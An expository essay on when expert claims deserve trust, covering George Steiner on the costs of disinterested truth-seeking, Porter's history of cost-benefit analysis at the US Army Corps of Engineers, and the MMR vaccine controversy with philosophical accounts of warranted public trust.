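For the sponsored report on the cancer drug, the question of freedom is whether the analysts could have published an unfavourable result without the manufacturer's permission, whether a statistician from a rival firm or a patients' group could obtain the spreadsheet, and whether anyone who depended on the manufacturer for the next contract kept doubts private. Bellarmine's case adds a question about scope, since people can also silence an objection by ruling that it belongs to another subject. If a health economist dismisses a nurse's complaint about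 side effects as anecdote, a reader can ask who decided that such complaints do not count as evidence and whether the nurse had any chance to dispute that decision.

Endorsements from specialists who expected the drug to fail, but changed their minds after seeing the data, are better evidence that the report can stand up to criticism than endorsements from those who expected it to work. A list of endorsements doesn't show whether the doubters were persuaded or merely went along. Nor does the fact that every AI company quotes a particular benchmark. To find out, someone has to ask the people who used to object.

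## George Steiner on whether the pursuit of truth can survive its social costs

Rorty thought people could stop describing truth as a match with reality without losing anything they needed. The literary critic George Steiner (1929–2020) thought disinterested truth-seeking was one of the best things in Western civilisation, but suspected it might also destroy that civilisation.

In autumn 1974 Steiner gave the Massey Lectures on Canadian radio, which became a short book, *Nostalgia for the Absolute*, later translated into Spanish as *Nostalgia del Absoluto* and into Romanian as *Nostalgia după absolut*. In the fifth and last talk, he asked whether truth has a future. He returned to the question in *Has Truth a Future?*, which Art and Popular Culture's *George Steiner* lists as the BBC's Bronowski Memorial Lecture for 1978. Jacob Bronowski was a mathematician who presented the television series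 *The Ascent of Man*. According to Garrido Gallardo's *George Steiner ¿Tiene futuro la verdad?*, he turned to biology and the human sciences after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so a lecture in his memory was a natural place to ask what harm knowledge can do.

### The hunger for total explanations

Steiner began the Massey Lectures with the decline of the churches. Christianity had given people in the West answers about what justice was, where history was heading and how knowledge should affect their conduct. He argued that its decline left these questions unanswered, and he read the previous 150 years of Western philosophy and politics as a series of attempts to answer them. He called the results "mythologies", and his main examples were Marxism, Freud's psychoanalysis and Claude Lévi-Strauss's anthropology. A mythology in his sense claims to explain the whole human condition. It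 has a founder, canonical texts and disciples, some of whom become heretics, and it develops its own language and symbols. *Coda (on George Steiner)* (Gillard, 1992) quotes Steiner as saying that "we are starving for guaranteed prophecy".

Freud wanted psychoanalysis to have a biological foundation. Steiner reported the philosopher Karl Popper's objection that it is a pseudo-science, because no experiment could show it to be false. Steiner also tentatively suggested that Freud's division of the mind into id, ego and superego owes something to the cellar, living quarters and attic of a middle-class Viennese house. Even if he was right about the house, that doesn't count against the theory, since a correct idea can come from anywhere. Popper's objection is more serious, especially given Steiner's remark elsewhere in the lectures that an honest mythology invites refutation. Steiner's reason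 was that a system that claims to explain everything collapses when it meets one really strong exception, and if Popper was right, psychoanalysis never ran that risk.

Steiner's claim was about what the systems of Marx and Freud have in common with religion and why people want them. He didn't claim to have refuted either thinker, and said he had neither the wish nor the competence to comment on technical matters such as Marx's theory of surplus value. He even granted that a convinced Marxist would be furious, with some justification, to hear his analysis called a mythology. If Steiner's claim is correct, scientists have a difficult audience, because most of their findings are partial and open to revision, which will disappoint people who want a guaranteed prophecy.

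### Thales, Archimedes and disinterested truth

*Has Truth a Future?* opens with two Greek stories. Thales, who according to legend predicted the solar eclipse of 585 BC, fell into a well because he wasn't watching the ground in front of him. When soldiers captured Syracuse in 212 BC, Archimedes was working on a problem about conic sections, the curves made by slicing through a cone, and did not hear them come into his garden to kill him. His machines had earlier held off the same attackers, but this problem was of no use to the city.

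Both men were disinterested inquirers, meaning that they wanted to know how things are, whether or not the answer was useful or welcome. Steiner regarded this kind of truth-seeking as a cultural inheritance that modern science received from the Greeks, and he did not think that people everywhere shared it.

This claim concerns where a practice came from, not whether its results are true, so it isn't relativism. Perhaps only a few cultures have calculated eclipses out of pure curiosity, but a correct prediction is correct for every culture. The more worrying implication is that an inherited practice can be lost. If Steiner is right, societies have to teach and fund disinterested inquiry, and nothing guarantees that they will continue to.

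### What the critics of objectivity say

The lecture also describes four other conceptions of truth, which Garrido Gallardo lists as rivals of the scientific one. For a mystic, truth is an inner light that seizes the soul. Dogmatic religion starts from revelation, but its believers may reason from it as strictly as any scientist, much as Bellarmine reasoned from scripture. Leo Tolstoy held that, on questions of ethics and sanity, an illiterate old peasant was worth far more than philosophers with their jargon or engineers with their empty promises. Steiner traced the fourth conception, which is political, to the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists that included Max Horkheimer, Theodor Adorno and Herbert Marcuse. In his summary, they held that objectivity, scientific laws, the distinction between true and false, and even logic are neither eternal nor neutral.

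Steiner was reporting these views, not endorsing them. The political one matters most for evaluation, and it combines claims of very different strength. Almost everyone would agree that people with money influence which questions scientists study. Money plausibly influences the answers too, given that Friedberg and colleagues found so few unfavourable conclusions in company-sponsored studies of cancer drugs. But neither point shows that the difference between true and false depends on who holds power. Anyone who complains that a sponsored report is too favourable assumes there is a fact about how well the drug works, whoever holds power.

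A critic who drops the claim about logic can still argue that the pursuit of truth should be postponed. Garrido Gallardo describes a climate of opinion in which people might postpone research for the sake of equality or somebody's immediate welfare. He asks whether a country should spend 2% of its GDP on research and development, or hundreds of millions of dollars on subatomic particles, while many places lack hospitals with even minimal equipment. A government may well decide to put the hospitals first without taking a position on whether particle physics is objective.

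### Unwelcome truths and dangerous ones

Besides costing money, research can do harm, which Steiner illustrated by quoting Bertrand Russell on the second law of thermodynamics. The law implies that energy left to itself spreads out and becomes less usable, just as a hot cup of tea cools to room temperature and never reheats itself. Russell concluded that the universe is running down, until nothing of the slightest interest will be possible anywhere. He allowed that people may say God will wind it up again, but thought they could say so only on faith, without scientific evidence.

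This truth is unwelcome because it takes away the hope that human achievements will last, but people can get used to it, and nobody will die from reading it. Atomic physics is dangerous because it gave people the means to destroy cities, and getting used to it does nothing to reduce that danger. The same discoveries led to nuclear medicine, as Garrido Gallardo points out, but in the early years of the research nobody could have obtained the medicine and also made sure that the bombs never followed.

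According to Garrido Gallardo, Steiner doubted that anyone would ever manage to restrain scientific and technical progress. At the end of the lecture he imagines an answer from Thales's well and the bloodstained garden in Syracuse. The answer is that truth matters more than man and is more interesting than he is, even when it puts his survival in question, and perhaps especially then. Steiner himself believes that truth has a future, but finds it less clear whether we do.

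In the Massey Lectures, Steiner also foresaw a collision between truth and human survival, and suggested that people can only soften it by continuing to ask questions as disinterestedly as possible. This advice is odd if disinterested inquiry causes the collision. It makes more sense for someone who thinks research will continue regardless, because honest inquirers are then at least more likely to notice the dangers. In *George Steiner*, an admiring essay, Heptonstall (2017) also attributes to him the warning that an obsessive pursuit of absolute truth can become predatory.

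History only partly supports the idea that nobody can restrain science. In July 1974, a few months before Steiner's broadcasts, a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Researchers largely complied, then resumed most of the work under safety rules that grew out of a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. So scientists can pause research when they worry about its consequences. But the biologists at Asilomar wanted to continue the work safely rather than abandon it for good, and Steiner's prediction was about the long run.

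### Steiner against Rorty

Rorty suspected that the idea of answering to the world was left over from religion, and he wanted people to outgrow it. Steiner also looked for remnants of religion in modern thought, and found them in Marx and Freud. But a truth that matters more than the people who seek it is itself rather like a god. Batlle (2018), in *George Steiner, barómetro de la verdad*, questions whether Steiner's own nostalgia for an absolute that gives language its truth is justified. A follower of Rorty could also ask who would benefit from a truth that no one was left to understand.

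Steiner feared the loss of the ideal. As Tilby (2020) recalls in *Steiner knew that truth needs God*, he claimed in a later book, *Real Presences*, that a culture of suspicion was corrupting academic and creative life and had led the notion of truth to unravel. Rorty expected scientists to keep their good habits without the ideal. The two predictions differ most where a truth is unwelcome. If the members of a community care only about reaching free agreement with one another, they have little reason to look for a fact that will make them all miserable. Rorty could fairly answer that curiosity was among the virtues he praised, but a curious person can find plenty of pleasant things to investigate, and Steiner's ideal gives a reason to investigate the unpleasant ones as well.

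Steiner's argument is weaker when he moves from defending the pursuit of truth to ranking it above human survival. Someone can believe that truth is worth seeking for its own sake, and that no vote can change what is true, and still think that human survival matters more. Similarly, parents who love music for its own sake will still leave a concert if their child is ill.

### Does the cost of a finding affect its accuracy?

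One could object that Steiner's conflict has nothing to do with accuracy. Suppose a laboratory alters a flu virus and reports that it spread to seven of ten healthy ferrets in neighbouring cages. The report may help vaccine makers prepare for a pandemic, or help somebody start one. Those possibilities are good reasons to think hard about whether to do the experiment and publish the result, but they do not change how many ferrets caught the virus.

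The possible consequences of a mistake can also change how much evidence people should ask for. A health minister might want a second experiment before ordering millions of doses of vaccine. But that is a decision about when to act, and it doesn't change how accurate the first experiment was.

This objection seems correct, and Steiner could accept it. A truth can threaten people's survival only if it remains true when they would be better off without it. But he could add that costs affect what a society knows even without changing any finding. Suppose a town has twenty wells, ten of them next to a tannery. The council is afraid of a panic and pays for tests on the other ten only. The chemist correctly reports that all ten are clean. Although every published result is accurate, residents who rely on her reports will probably conclude that the town's water is safe, and half of them may be drinking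 poison.

He could also say that keeping the two questions apart is part of the inheritance he wanted to protect. People find it hard to judge evidence for a conclusion they dread, and those who are used to asking first whether a result is harmful may get worse at judging whether it is true. This is a psychological claim, and a philosophical argument can't supply the evidence it needs. Steiner's argument is about why people should seek truth and what they may lose by doing so, so a reader could accept all of it and still not know which experts to rely on.

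### Who should control inquiry?

George Steiner asked whether inquiry is worth its dangers. Rudolf Steiner (1861–1925), the Austrian founder of the spiritual movement anthroposophy, addressed the related question of who should control it. In 1919 he proposed a threefold social order in which cultural life, including science and education, would govern itself separately from the state and the economy. Teachers and researchers, rather than ministers or businessmen, would run their institutions. Self-government would protect the freedom to report unwelcome findings, but it wouldn't make the findings accurate, since a profession accountable only to itself can share a mistake for a long time. It also wouldn't settle what researchers should do with a discovery that could kill people.

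Evaluators of AI systems can face the same kind of choice, though this is an inference from George Steiner's argument and not something he wrote. Suppose an evaluator finds that an AI model can break into the software that controls a power grid. If the evaluator publishes the full method, other specialists can repeat the test and look for mistakes, but criminals can repeat it too. Publishing only the conclusion makes an attack less likely and leaves the result just as accurate, but outsiders have less evidence that it is accurate because fewer critics can check the method for errors. The evaluator could restore some of that checking by showing the details to a few independent specialists who agree to keep them secret, but everyone else would then have to depend on those specialists as well as on the evaluator.

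## The US Army Corps of Engineers and why distrusted experts turn to numbers

Experts whom outsiders do not trust can publicly commit to a rule of calculation and follow it, so that anyone who doubts them can redo the sums. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian of science Theodore Porter argued that this explains much of the authority of numbers in public life. He thought that economists and psychologists, who are often assumed to measure things because they want to be like physicists, had at least as much in common with accountants. Accountants follow strict rules because courts and regulators will not accept their unaided opinion. One of Porter's main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, the branch of the army that builds dams, levees and shipping channels for civilian use.

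### How the Corps came to calculate

The Corps was already producing economic figures early in the twentieth century. Porter writes in the book's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis* that people usually accepted these figures on the Corps's authority alone, so it had little need for standard methods. The congressmen who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts, and as Porter explains in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), they did not inquire very closely.

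Under the *Flood Control Act of 1936*, the federal government should help to control floods if "the benefits to whomsoever they may accrue are in excess of the estimated costs". The National Research Council's *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004) quotes Porter's description of the act as an effort by Congress "to control its own bad habits". The old habits are still visible in the act, which also authorises a long list of projects. For two small ones in Mississippi, costing $50,000 and $35,000, it notes "no report to Congress" and adds that the data are in the office of the Chief of Engineers.

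According to Porter, the law changed little at first, but it came with a huge increase in spending on water projects, which attracted opponents. Electricity companies saw power from government dams as creeping socialism. They also complained that the Corps overestimated the value of its electricity by ignoring how demand rises and falls during the day. Railways, which competed with barges for freight, said that sheltered bureaucrats did not understand what shippers needed. Both industries sent representatives to congressional hearings, where they made the Corps explain how it had taken its samples, how much freight it expected on a waterway, how much shippers would save, and what interest rate it had assumed. They rarely won, but they made it very hard for the Corps to defend a figure by appealing to its engineers' judgement.

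Other government agencies caused even more trouble. The Bureau of Reclamation built irrigation dams in the western states, while the Corps was responsible for flood control, and both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the job would go to the Bureau if the dam's benefits were mainly in irrigation, and to the Corps if they were mainly in flood control. But the directive didn't specify how to measure benefits, and the agencies used different methods that gave contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than ten years. Jerome Ravetz adds in his review of the book, *In Numbers We Trust* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997), that large and small farmers with competing interests manipulated the analyses.

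The agencies tried to negotiate a common method and failed. They then had to justify their makeshift techniques by economic principles, under the supervision of the Bureau of the Budget and later the courts, and they increasingly hired academic economists to do it. Engineers had been doing cost-benefit analysis for years before this political fight brought in the economists.

### Why French engineers and British actuaries could use discretion

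Porter argues that strict quantification spreads where experts are too weak politically to rely on their own judgement. He defines an elite as people entitled to use discretion in matters of public interest. "There's certainly power in having the authority to deviate from the rules", he says in *The Greatest Number*, an interview with Adam Florin. He thinks accountants and public engineers often lacked the credibility to deviate from them.

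The engineers of the French state had that credibility. They also had the mathematics and the economics. *The engineer as judge* describes how French engineers began using calculus in the eighteenth century. An essay from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences traces the theory and practice of benefit-cost analysis back to at least 1844, when Jules Dupuit, himself a state engineer, studied how to make better decisions about investing in bridges. The method developed relatively little until the US government adopted it in the 1930s. French engineers also came under pressure to turn their judgement into rules that anyone could apply, but they resisted. In his review essay on the book, Hagendijk reports Porter's explanation that they were a professional elite firmly integrated into a centralised state. This comparison supports Porter well. The idea had been available for ninety years, so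 knowing about it cannot explain why the Corps adopted it.

British actuaries, who calculate how much money an insurer needs to meet future claims, had similar success. After serious scandals in Victorian insurance, the government tried to impose standard accounts. According to Ravetz, the actuaries and accountants argued that the public should rely on their skill and that too much openness would cause needless alarm. They proposed informal, private understandings with the authorities instead. American accountants made much the same case in the 1920s and 1930s, saying that figures alone often mislead and that interpreting them is an art, but they lost. They had to set up their own standards board to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating everything.

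Porter sees the same pattern in science. High-energy physicists have great prestige, and they rely heavily on knowing which colleagues do good work. American drug regulators adopted statistical tests because their field was full of conflict and outsiders could not easily tell their judgement from arbitrariness. Psychologists, whose discipline had less prestige than physics, also adopted these tests early and enthusiastically. In one edition of its manual, the American Psychological Association told researchers to "treat the result like an income tax return", taking what was due to them and no more.

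### Is weakness the right explanation?

The Corps had allies in Congress, won most of its fights with the railways and utilities, and kept building dams. It was weak only in that powerful opponents could demand to see its calculations. Porter's claim is more convincing if "weak" means exposed to this kind of challenge rather than unable to get its way.

Calling a profession weak could also make the argument circular. Porter writes that accountants' deference to routine "displays their lack of elite status". If historians recognise weak professions by their reliance on rules, they can't then use weakness to explain the rules. They need separate evidence of weakness, such as hostile hearings or a lost fight with a regulator. Porter has this for the Corps and for American accountants. But he is comparing a handful of professions in countries that differed in many other ways. The amount of money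 that Congress began to spend in the 1930s would also probably have led to closer accounting even if everyone had trusted the engineers.

Hagendijk counted more than 40 reviews of the book and noted that many reviewers liked it and some despised it. Quantification can call for more judgement, so the common reading that numbers replace judgement is too simple. The designers of a drug trial have to decide which patients to admit, what counts as recovery and how long to follow people after treatment. Someone who had never had to produce a number might not think about these questions. Porter discussed such trials in *On the virtues and disadvantage of quantification for democratic life*, a reply to Ed Levy's work on numbers in medicine. He accepted that the trials have a persuasive scientific rationale, but maintained that political and social demands had also shaped them. He opposed both blind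 admiration and sweeping rejection of numbers.

He had already conceded part of the objection in 1996, when he wrote that accountants' grey suits conceal many acts of judgement. Statisticians have disagreed fiercely about methods almost from the beginning. Ronald Fisher developed one approach to testing in the 1920s and 1930s, and Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed a rival one. Psychologists and sociologists then wrote textbooks that blended different schools and taught students that there was one correct way to analyse data. Students could follow the rules without exercising judgement because the textbook writers had already exercised it in choosing them.

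### A dam that passes at 3% and fails at 6%

Porter calls following public rules in this way "mechanical objectivity." A calculation is objective in this sense if any two experts would get the same answer, even if that answer is inaccurate.

Here is an invented example. A dam costs 100 to build, all of it now, and yields benefits of 5 a year for the next 50 years. The benefits add up to 250, but most of them are a long way off, and economists count later benefits for less because money in hand now could earn interest in the meantime. If the interest rate is *r*, the benefits are worth this much today:

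5/(1 + r) + 5/(1 + r)² + … + 5/(1 + r)⁵⁰ = 5 × [1 − (1 + r)⁻⁵⁰] ÷ r

At 3% the sum is about 129, so benefits exceed costs and the dam passes, but at 6% the sum is about 79 and the dam fails. The difference comes mostly from the distant years. The 5 received in the fiftieth year is worth 1.14 today at 3% and 0.27 at 6%. The dam breaks even at about 4.4%.

The choice of discount rate depends partly on what else the money could earn and partly on how much people today should give up for those who will be alive in 50 years. The second question is ethical, so engineers can't determine the rate by surveying the river. A rule can only take the choice away from the engineer who wants to build the dam. The National Research Council describes Corps guidance from 2000 that had planners use a rate published by headquarters and a period of up to 50 years, or up to 100 for multipurpose reservoirs. Everyone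 can see this rate, and it's the same for a dam in a powerful congressman's district as for any other, but someone at headquarters still chose it, and publishing it doesn't make it correct.

The yearly benefit of 5 is different because it is a forecast, which can be wrong. If silt fills the reservoir faster than expected and the dam yields only 3 a year, the benefits at 3% are worth about 77, and the country has lost money. Ten clerks working from the original forecast would all have calculated 129. Their agreement is like that of repeated readings from a bathroom scale that is always 2 kg too high. A single number for an AI model's ability can also be repeatable but wrong.

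### What the rules leave out

Rules can also lead to the wrong answer by leaving things out. Moving freight from lorries to barges may reduce road deaths, but the National Research Council found that the Corps's rules did not let planners count the lives saved as a benefit of a waterway. Planners also could not easily put a value on the lives that a flood-control project would save. They could count a day of ordinary outdoor recreation, valued in 2002 at between $2.90 and $8.69 depending on how it scored in a points system for quality. Planners could therefore follow the rules exactly without fully assessing whether a project was worth its cost to the country.

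Economists have objected to the strict test too, though not in response to Porter. In 1996 eleven prominent economists, including Kenneth Arrow, wrote that benefit-cost analysis is "neither necessary nor sufficient for designing sensible public policy". They wanted agencies to carry it out for all major regulations, report the uncertainties, and explain any decision to go ahead when costs far exceeded benefits. But they didn't want agency heads to be bound by a strict benefit-cost test. The National Research Council agreed, noting that a total doesn't show who gains and who loses, that the estimates may be very uncertain, and that some things, such as the survival of species, may have no sensible price. It added that the 1936 act nevertheless required the Corps to apply the strict test.

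Most of what looks crude in the Corps's version of cost-benefit analysis comes from the pass mark, and economists who are free to choose prefer the analysis without it. Porter's history is therefore not a case against cost-benefit analysis in general. The economists' preference fits his account quite well, since he describes experts who would like to use discretion but are not allowed to by Congress.

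A public rule does not always end the argument, even though that was much of the reason for having one. The Cato Institute describes a fight over flood control in Washington state's Chehalis Basin that has lasted more than a century, and concludes that benefit-cost analysis failed to resolve the deadlock and even contributed to it.

### Do political origins make a number wrong?

Political pressure on the Corps doesn't prove that its figures were merely political. The Corps may have forecast freight because the railways attacked it, but whether the forecast was right depended on how much freight the barges went on to carry. The railways also asked good questions about the forecast, even though their motives were selfish.

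Porter doesn't make this mistake. He explicitly leaves aside the use of "objective" to mean "true", and he ends his 1996 article by saying that modern methods of quantification are not "evil or false". David Livingstone's review, *Why We Trust Numbers More Than People* (Christianity Today, 1997), remarks that Porter deliberately avoids the quarrel between realists and relativists. A believer in the correspondence theory of truth and a follower of Rorty could therefore both accept Porter's history. It explains why people came to demand numbers, but it gives little help in deciding which numbers to believe.

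Public rules do help with that, because they give critics something to check. In 1992 the Corps reported that deepening the Delaware River's shipping channel from 40 to 45 feet was economically justified. Ten years later GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, checked the figures. Its *Delaware River Deepening Project* (2002) lists miscalculations, invalid assumptions and badly outdated information. The Corps had claimed benefits of $40.1 million a year, but GAO found credible support for only about $13.3 million. That December the Corps announced a new analysis, which an outside panel had reviewed. According to Marine Link's *Delaware River Main Channel Deepening Project Justified* (2002), the project was still justified, with $1.18 in benefits for every $1 spent. GAO later found that the Corps's reanalysis, completed in 2004, had dealt with many of the earlier problems.

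The Delaware figures gave auditors much more to examine than a general's word that the channel was worth deepening would have. The closed British style of regulation has its own failures. Ravetz blames the mad cow disease epidemic largely on government complacency, including the failure to keep a database of affected herds. Still, the Delaware figures stood for a decade before professional auditors discredited them, so the fact that a number can be checked is weak evidence that anyone has checked it.

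Manipulation is harder to catch than error. Suppose an official wants the hypothetical dam built. Headquarters has set the rate at 6%, which he can't change, but if he raises the forecast of yearly benefits from 5 to 6.35, the total comes to just over 100 and the dam passes. He has followed the public rule, so a critic who redoes the arithmetic will get the same answer, and will find the problem only by asking where the extra 1.35 came from.

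Something similar happened on the Mississippi. In February 2000 Donald Sweeney, a Corps economist, told the federal office that protects whistleblowers that his superiors had manipulated a $54 million study to justify larger locks on the upper Mississippi and Illinois rivers, a project that would cost about $1 billion. Government Executive's *Army IG says Corps of Engineers rigged data on huge project* (2000) reports that the army's inspector general found top Corps officials had changed data in the analysis. The inspector general also found a bias towards large construction projects but no evidence of blatant fraud, according to Carter's report for Congress, *Army Corps of Engineers* (2001). A separate National Research Council panel judged the Corps's general approach to estimating benefits sound but its application of the models flawed. CBS News quotes the inspector general's impression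 that some employees "had no confidence in the integrity" of the Corps's study processes.

The Corps's defenders told Congress that critics were picking out a few complicated and untypical cases. They may have been right, since nobody had audited a random sample of the Corps's studies. But the locks study shows that public rules are weakest at exposing what happens before publication. Sweeney had been the study's technical manager, so he knew what the analysis had looked like before his superiors intervened, and he was willing to say so. Even with their lawyers and experts, the railways could have checked every sum in the published version without learning about the earlier analysis.

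## The MMR vaccine controversy and when public trust is warranted

In February 1998, *The Lancet* published a paper in which Andrew Wakefield, a gastroenterologist at the Royal Free Hospital in London, and his co-authors suggested that the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) could trigger bowel disease and autism in children. Like the critics of the Corps's locks study, readers could see only the published version. The paper's claim was wrong, but it frightened many parents, and philosophers have since used the case to work out when the public should trust scientists.

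### Twelve children

The paper described twelve children whom doctors had referred to the hospital. The parents of eight linked the start of their child's behavioural problems to the vaccine. The paper had no comparison group. About nine in ten British children had the vaccine at the time, so one would expect about eleven of any twelve autistic children to have had it, even if it was harmless.

In a commentary in the same issue, Robert Chen and Frank DeStefano pointed out further problems, which the philosophers Gürol Irzik and Faik Kurtulmus summarise in *What Is Epistemic Public Trust in Science?* (2019). Wakefield's group was known for its interest in the vaccine and bowel disease, so it was likely to see children with this combination. Parents find it hard to date the first signs of autism, which tend to appear at about the age when children have the vaccine. The team also hadn't reported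 finding vaccine virus in the children's bowels or brains.

At a press conference, Wakefield went further than the paper and suggested that three single vaccines would be safer, which some of his co-authors immediately rejected. The Medical Research Council, which funds medical research in Britain, convened 37 experts, who found no evidence of a link. In December 2001 it published a much longer review, which reached the same conclusion using studies from Britain, the US and Finland. In February 2002 the BBC programme *Panorama* took up Wakefield's claims, and measles broke out in London and northern England. By mid-September the main British news outlets had run 285 stories about MMR and autism. About half of the press stories gave Wakefield's claims and the scientific consensus equal coverage, and 32% contained only information against the vaccine.

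In England, about 92% of children in the mid-1990s had a first dose of MMR by their second birthday. This fell to about 80% in 2003–04 and did not return to 92% until 2012–13. The lowest point came two years after the Medical Research Council's review, when the evidence against a link between MMR and autism was much stronger than it had been in 1998. Even then, most children were vaccinated. Vaccination is also only a rough measure of trust, because some families miss appointments for unrelated reasons.

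Ten of Wakefield's twelve co-authors withdrew their support for the claim in March 2004. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in February 2010, and later that year the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, struck Wakefield off for serious professional misconduct. According to Irzik and Kurtulmus, he had manipulated his patients' data and hidden several conflicts of interest, including his involvement in a patent application for a new measles vaccine and substantial Legal Aid funding to look for a link that would support a lawsuit against vaccine manufacturers.

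### What the Danish registers show

To find out whether the MMR vaccine causes autism, researchers have to compare large numbers of vaccinated and unvaccinated children. Denmark is a good place for this because doctors must report to national health registers, so researchers don't have to rely on parents' memories. In 2002 Kreesten Madsen and colleagues published a study of 537,303 Danish children born between 1991 and 1998. The vaccinated children's risk of autism was 0.92 times that of the unvaccinated children (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.24). NZ Skeptics' *No link between MMR vaccination and autism* (2019) reports that the team concluded the risk was the same in both groups.

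Hviid, Hansen and colleagues (2019), in *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism*, repeated the comparison with 657,461 children born between 1999 and 2010, none of whom had been in the earlier study. They followed the children from their first birthday until August 2013, when 6,517 had an autism diagnosis. After adjusting for age, sex and other risk factors, they found a hazard ratio of 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02), meaning that vaccinated children were diagnosed at 0.93 times the rate of unvaccinated children.

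The later study's main improvement on the 2002 study is a narrower interval. The 2002 result was compatible with a 24% increase in risk, while the later one is compatible with an increase of at most about 2%. No study can show that an effect is exactly zero, but an increase of 2% would be very small. Roughly 1% of the children had a diagnosis, so it would mean about two extra cases among 10,000 children.

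An average could hide harm to a few susceptible children, so Hviid and colleagues looked separately at children with autistic siblings, children with other risk factors, and particular periods after vaccination. They found no consistent increase in autism in any of these analyses, though they acknowledged that they had not reviewed individual medical charts. The Danish Ministry of Health and the Novo Nordisk Foundation funded the study. The foundation controls a drug company, but not one that makes MMR vaccines.

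### Basic trust

In 2002 some parents trusted Wakefield and others trusted the Medical Research Council, so trust alone can't be what matters. Irzik and Kurtulmus ask when it is warranted. Suppose that a mother hears from the council's scientists that the evidence doesn't support a link between MMR and autism. She has what they call warranted basic trust only if four conditions hold:

1. The scientists believe the claim and tell her honestly, without leaving out anything important.
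2. She takes the fact that they believe it and have told her as a strong reason to believe it too, though other evidence could outweigh that reason.
3. The claim comes from reliable research, carried out by methods that make it sufficiently likely to be true.
4. She relies on them because she has good reasons to think that the research was reliable and that they are being honest.

Being told matters because people can learn from someone's beliefs without trusting that person. A dictator who fears poison may drink only water that his aide has drunk first. He learns that the aide thinks the water is safe, but he doesn't trust the aide. The condition about research uses Goldman's idea of reliability, so a claim can meet it and still be false.

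A father who believed Wakefield in 1998 had quite good reasons. Wakefield was a doctor at a major teaching hospital and had published in one of the world's most respected medical journals. The father's trust was still unwarranted, because the research was unreliable and Wakefield had hidden important facts about it. Irzik and Kurtulmus accept that people can misplace their trust without being at fault.

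Good reasons for trust also differ between groups. In the Tuskegee experiments, American doctors deceived Black men with syphilis and left them untreated for decades. African Americans who know this may reasonably ask for more evidence of a doctor's honesty than other patients do.

### How much evidence is enough?

Scientists who do honest and reliable work still have to decide how sure they should be before they call a vaccine safe. They may accept a false claim or reject a true one, and philosophers call the risk of either error inductive risk. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that how much evidence a scientist needs depends on how bad a mistake would be.

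Imagine a laboratory that tests batches of vaccine for a dangerous contaminant. Its staff judge that releasing a contaminated batch would do 1,000 units of harm, and that throwing away a clean one would do 10. If *p* is the probability that a batch is contaminated, they should release it only when

*p* × 1,000 < (1 − *p*) × 10

which means when *p* is below about 1%. Tests on one batch put the probability at 5%, so they throw it away. Now suppose that there is a measles epidemic and vaccine is scarce. Throwing away a clean batch would leave children unprotected and do 100 units of harm instead of 10. The threshold rises to about 9%, and the staff should release the same batch on the same evidence.

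The public has a good claim to influence the weights given to the outcomes (1,000, 10 and 100), because the harm would fall on its children and a degree in chemistry doesn't qualify anyone to say how much worse one outcome is than another. The estimated 5% chance of contamination should depend on the test results and not on public opinion, since neither the public nor the staff determines whether the batch is contaminated.

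The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject anything. They can report a probability, such as 5%, and leave the decision to someone else. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports 5% has accepted that 5% is the right figure. She had to decide which readings to discard and when to stop testing, and she could have made mistakes in either direction. Rudner was right, but reporting a probability still lets other people make much of the value judgement. It helps less when a health agency has to tell parents whether to vaccinate. Douglas (2023), in *The importance of values for science*, also argues that social and ethical values have a proper role in judging whether the evidence for a claim is enough.

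### Enhanced trust

Irzik and Kurtulmus add two conditions for cases where the public's welfare is at stake. The scientists must weigh the two kinds of error in agreement with the mother's assessment, and she must have good reasons to think that they do. If all six conditions hold, her trust counts as warranted enhanced trust.

Two philosophers compare two teaching assistants who each report a student for cheating. The lecturer thinks both assistants are honest and competent, but is especially worried about accusing an innocent student. One assistant shares this worry, while the other mainly wants to catch every cheat. The lecturer will act more readily on the first assistant's report. In *Well-Ordered Science and Public Trust in Science*, the same philosophers imagine a cautious saver asking for advice about a new company. If a competent adviser who enjoys risk tells her to invest everything,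 she should invest only some of her money. If an equally competent but cautious adviser says the same, she can invest all of it. Basic trust is therefore still useful, but it calls for some precautions.

Irzik and Kurtulmus think that parents could reasonably have withheld enhanced trust over MMR. If health officials wrongly announced that the vaccine caused autism, vaccination would fall and measles could spread through the whole population. If one mother refuses a safe vaccine, her child runs little risk as long as most other children are vaccinated. But if she accepts a vaccine that does cause autism, her child may develop it. She might therefore want stronger evidence of safety than the officials do. Irzik and Kurtulmus had no data on how parents or scientists weighed these errors, and they call their conclusion tentative.

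The argument also becomes weaker as more parents act on it. When only 80% of children are vaccinated, measles comes back, and a mother who refuses the vaccine puts her own child in more danger. Better evidence weakens the argument too. The evidence now rules out more than about two extra diagnoses per 10,000 children, so a parent and an official would have to weigh the errors extremely differently to disagree about what to do. Differences in values mattered more around 1998, when there was little evidence.

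The mother also cannot easily know how scientists weigh errors. Irzik and Kurtulmus suggest citizens' panels, in which a representative group questions scientists for days or weeks and the media report the outcome. They also think a more diverse group of scientists is more likely to reflect the public's concerns. DiMarco (2023), in *Cooperative Epistemic Trustworthiness*, objects that such accounts neglect how experts are supposed to learn what their audience values. She proposes that experts and laypeople refine their value judgements together, over several rounds.

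### Can people trust what they cannot judge?

Most parents cannot assess a study of autism rates, so they have to look at credentials, conflicts of interest and agreement among experts. Irzik and Kurtulmus think that even in 2002 parents could, with some effort, tell from these whom to trust. The Medical Research Council's review gave its members' credentials and possible conflicts of interest, included questions from laypeople, and explained what evidence would establish a causal link.

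This seems too generous. A parent had to know that the review existed, find it on the council's website, and believe it over newspapers that presented the dispute as evenly balanced. The signs of reliability that were easiest to recognize were also slow to change. *The Lancet* took twelve years to fully retract Wakefield's paper, long after most specialists had rejected its claim.

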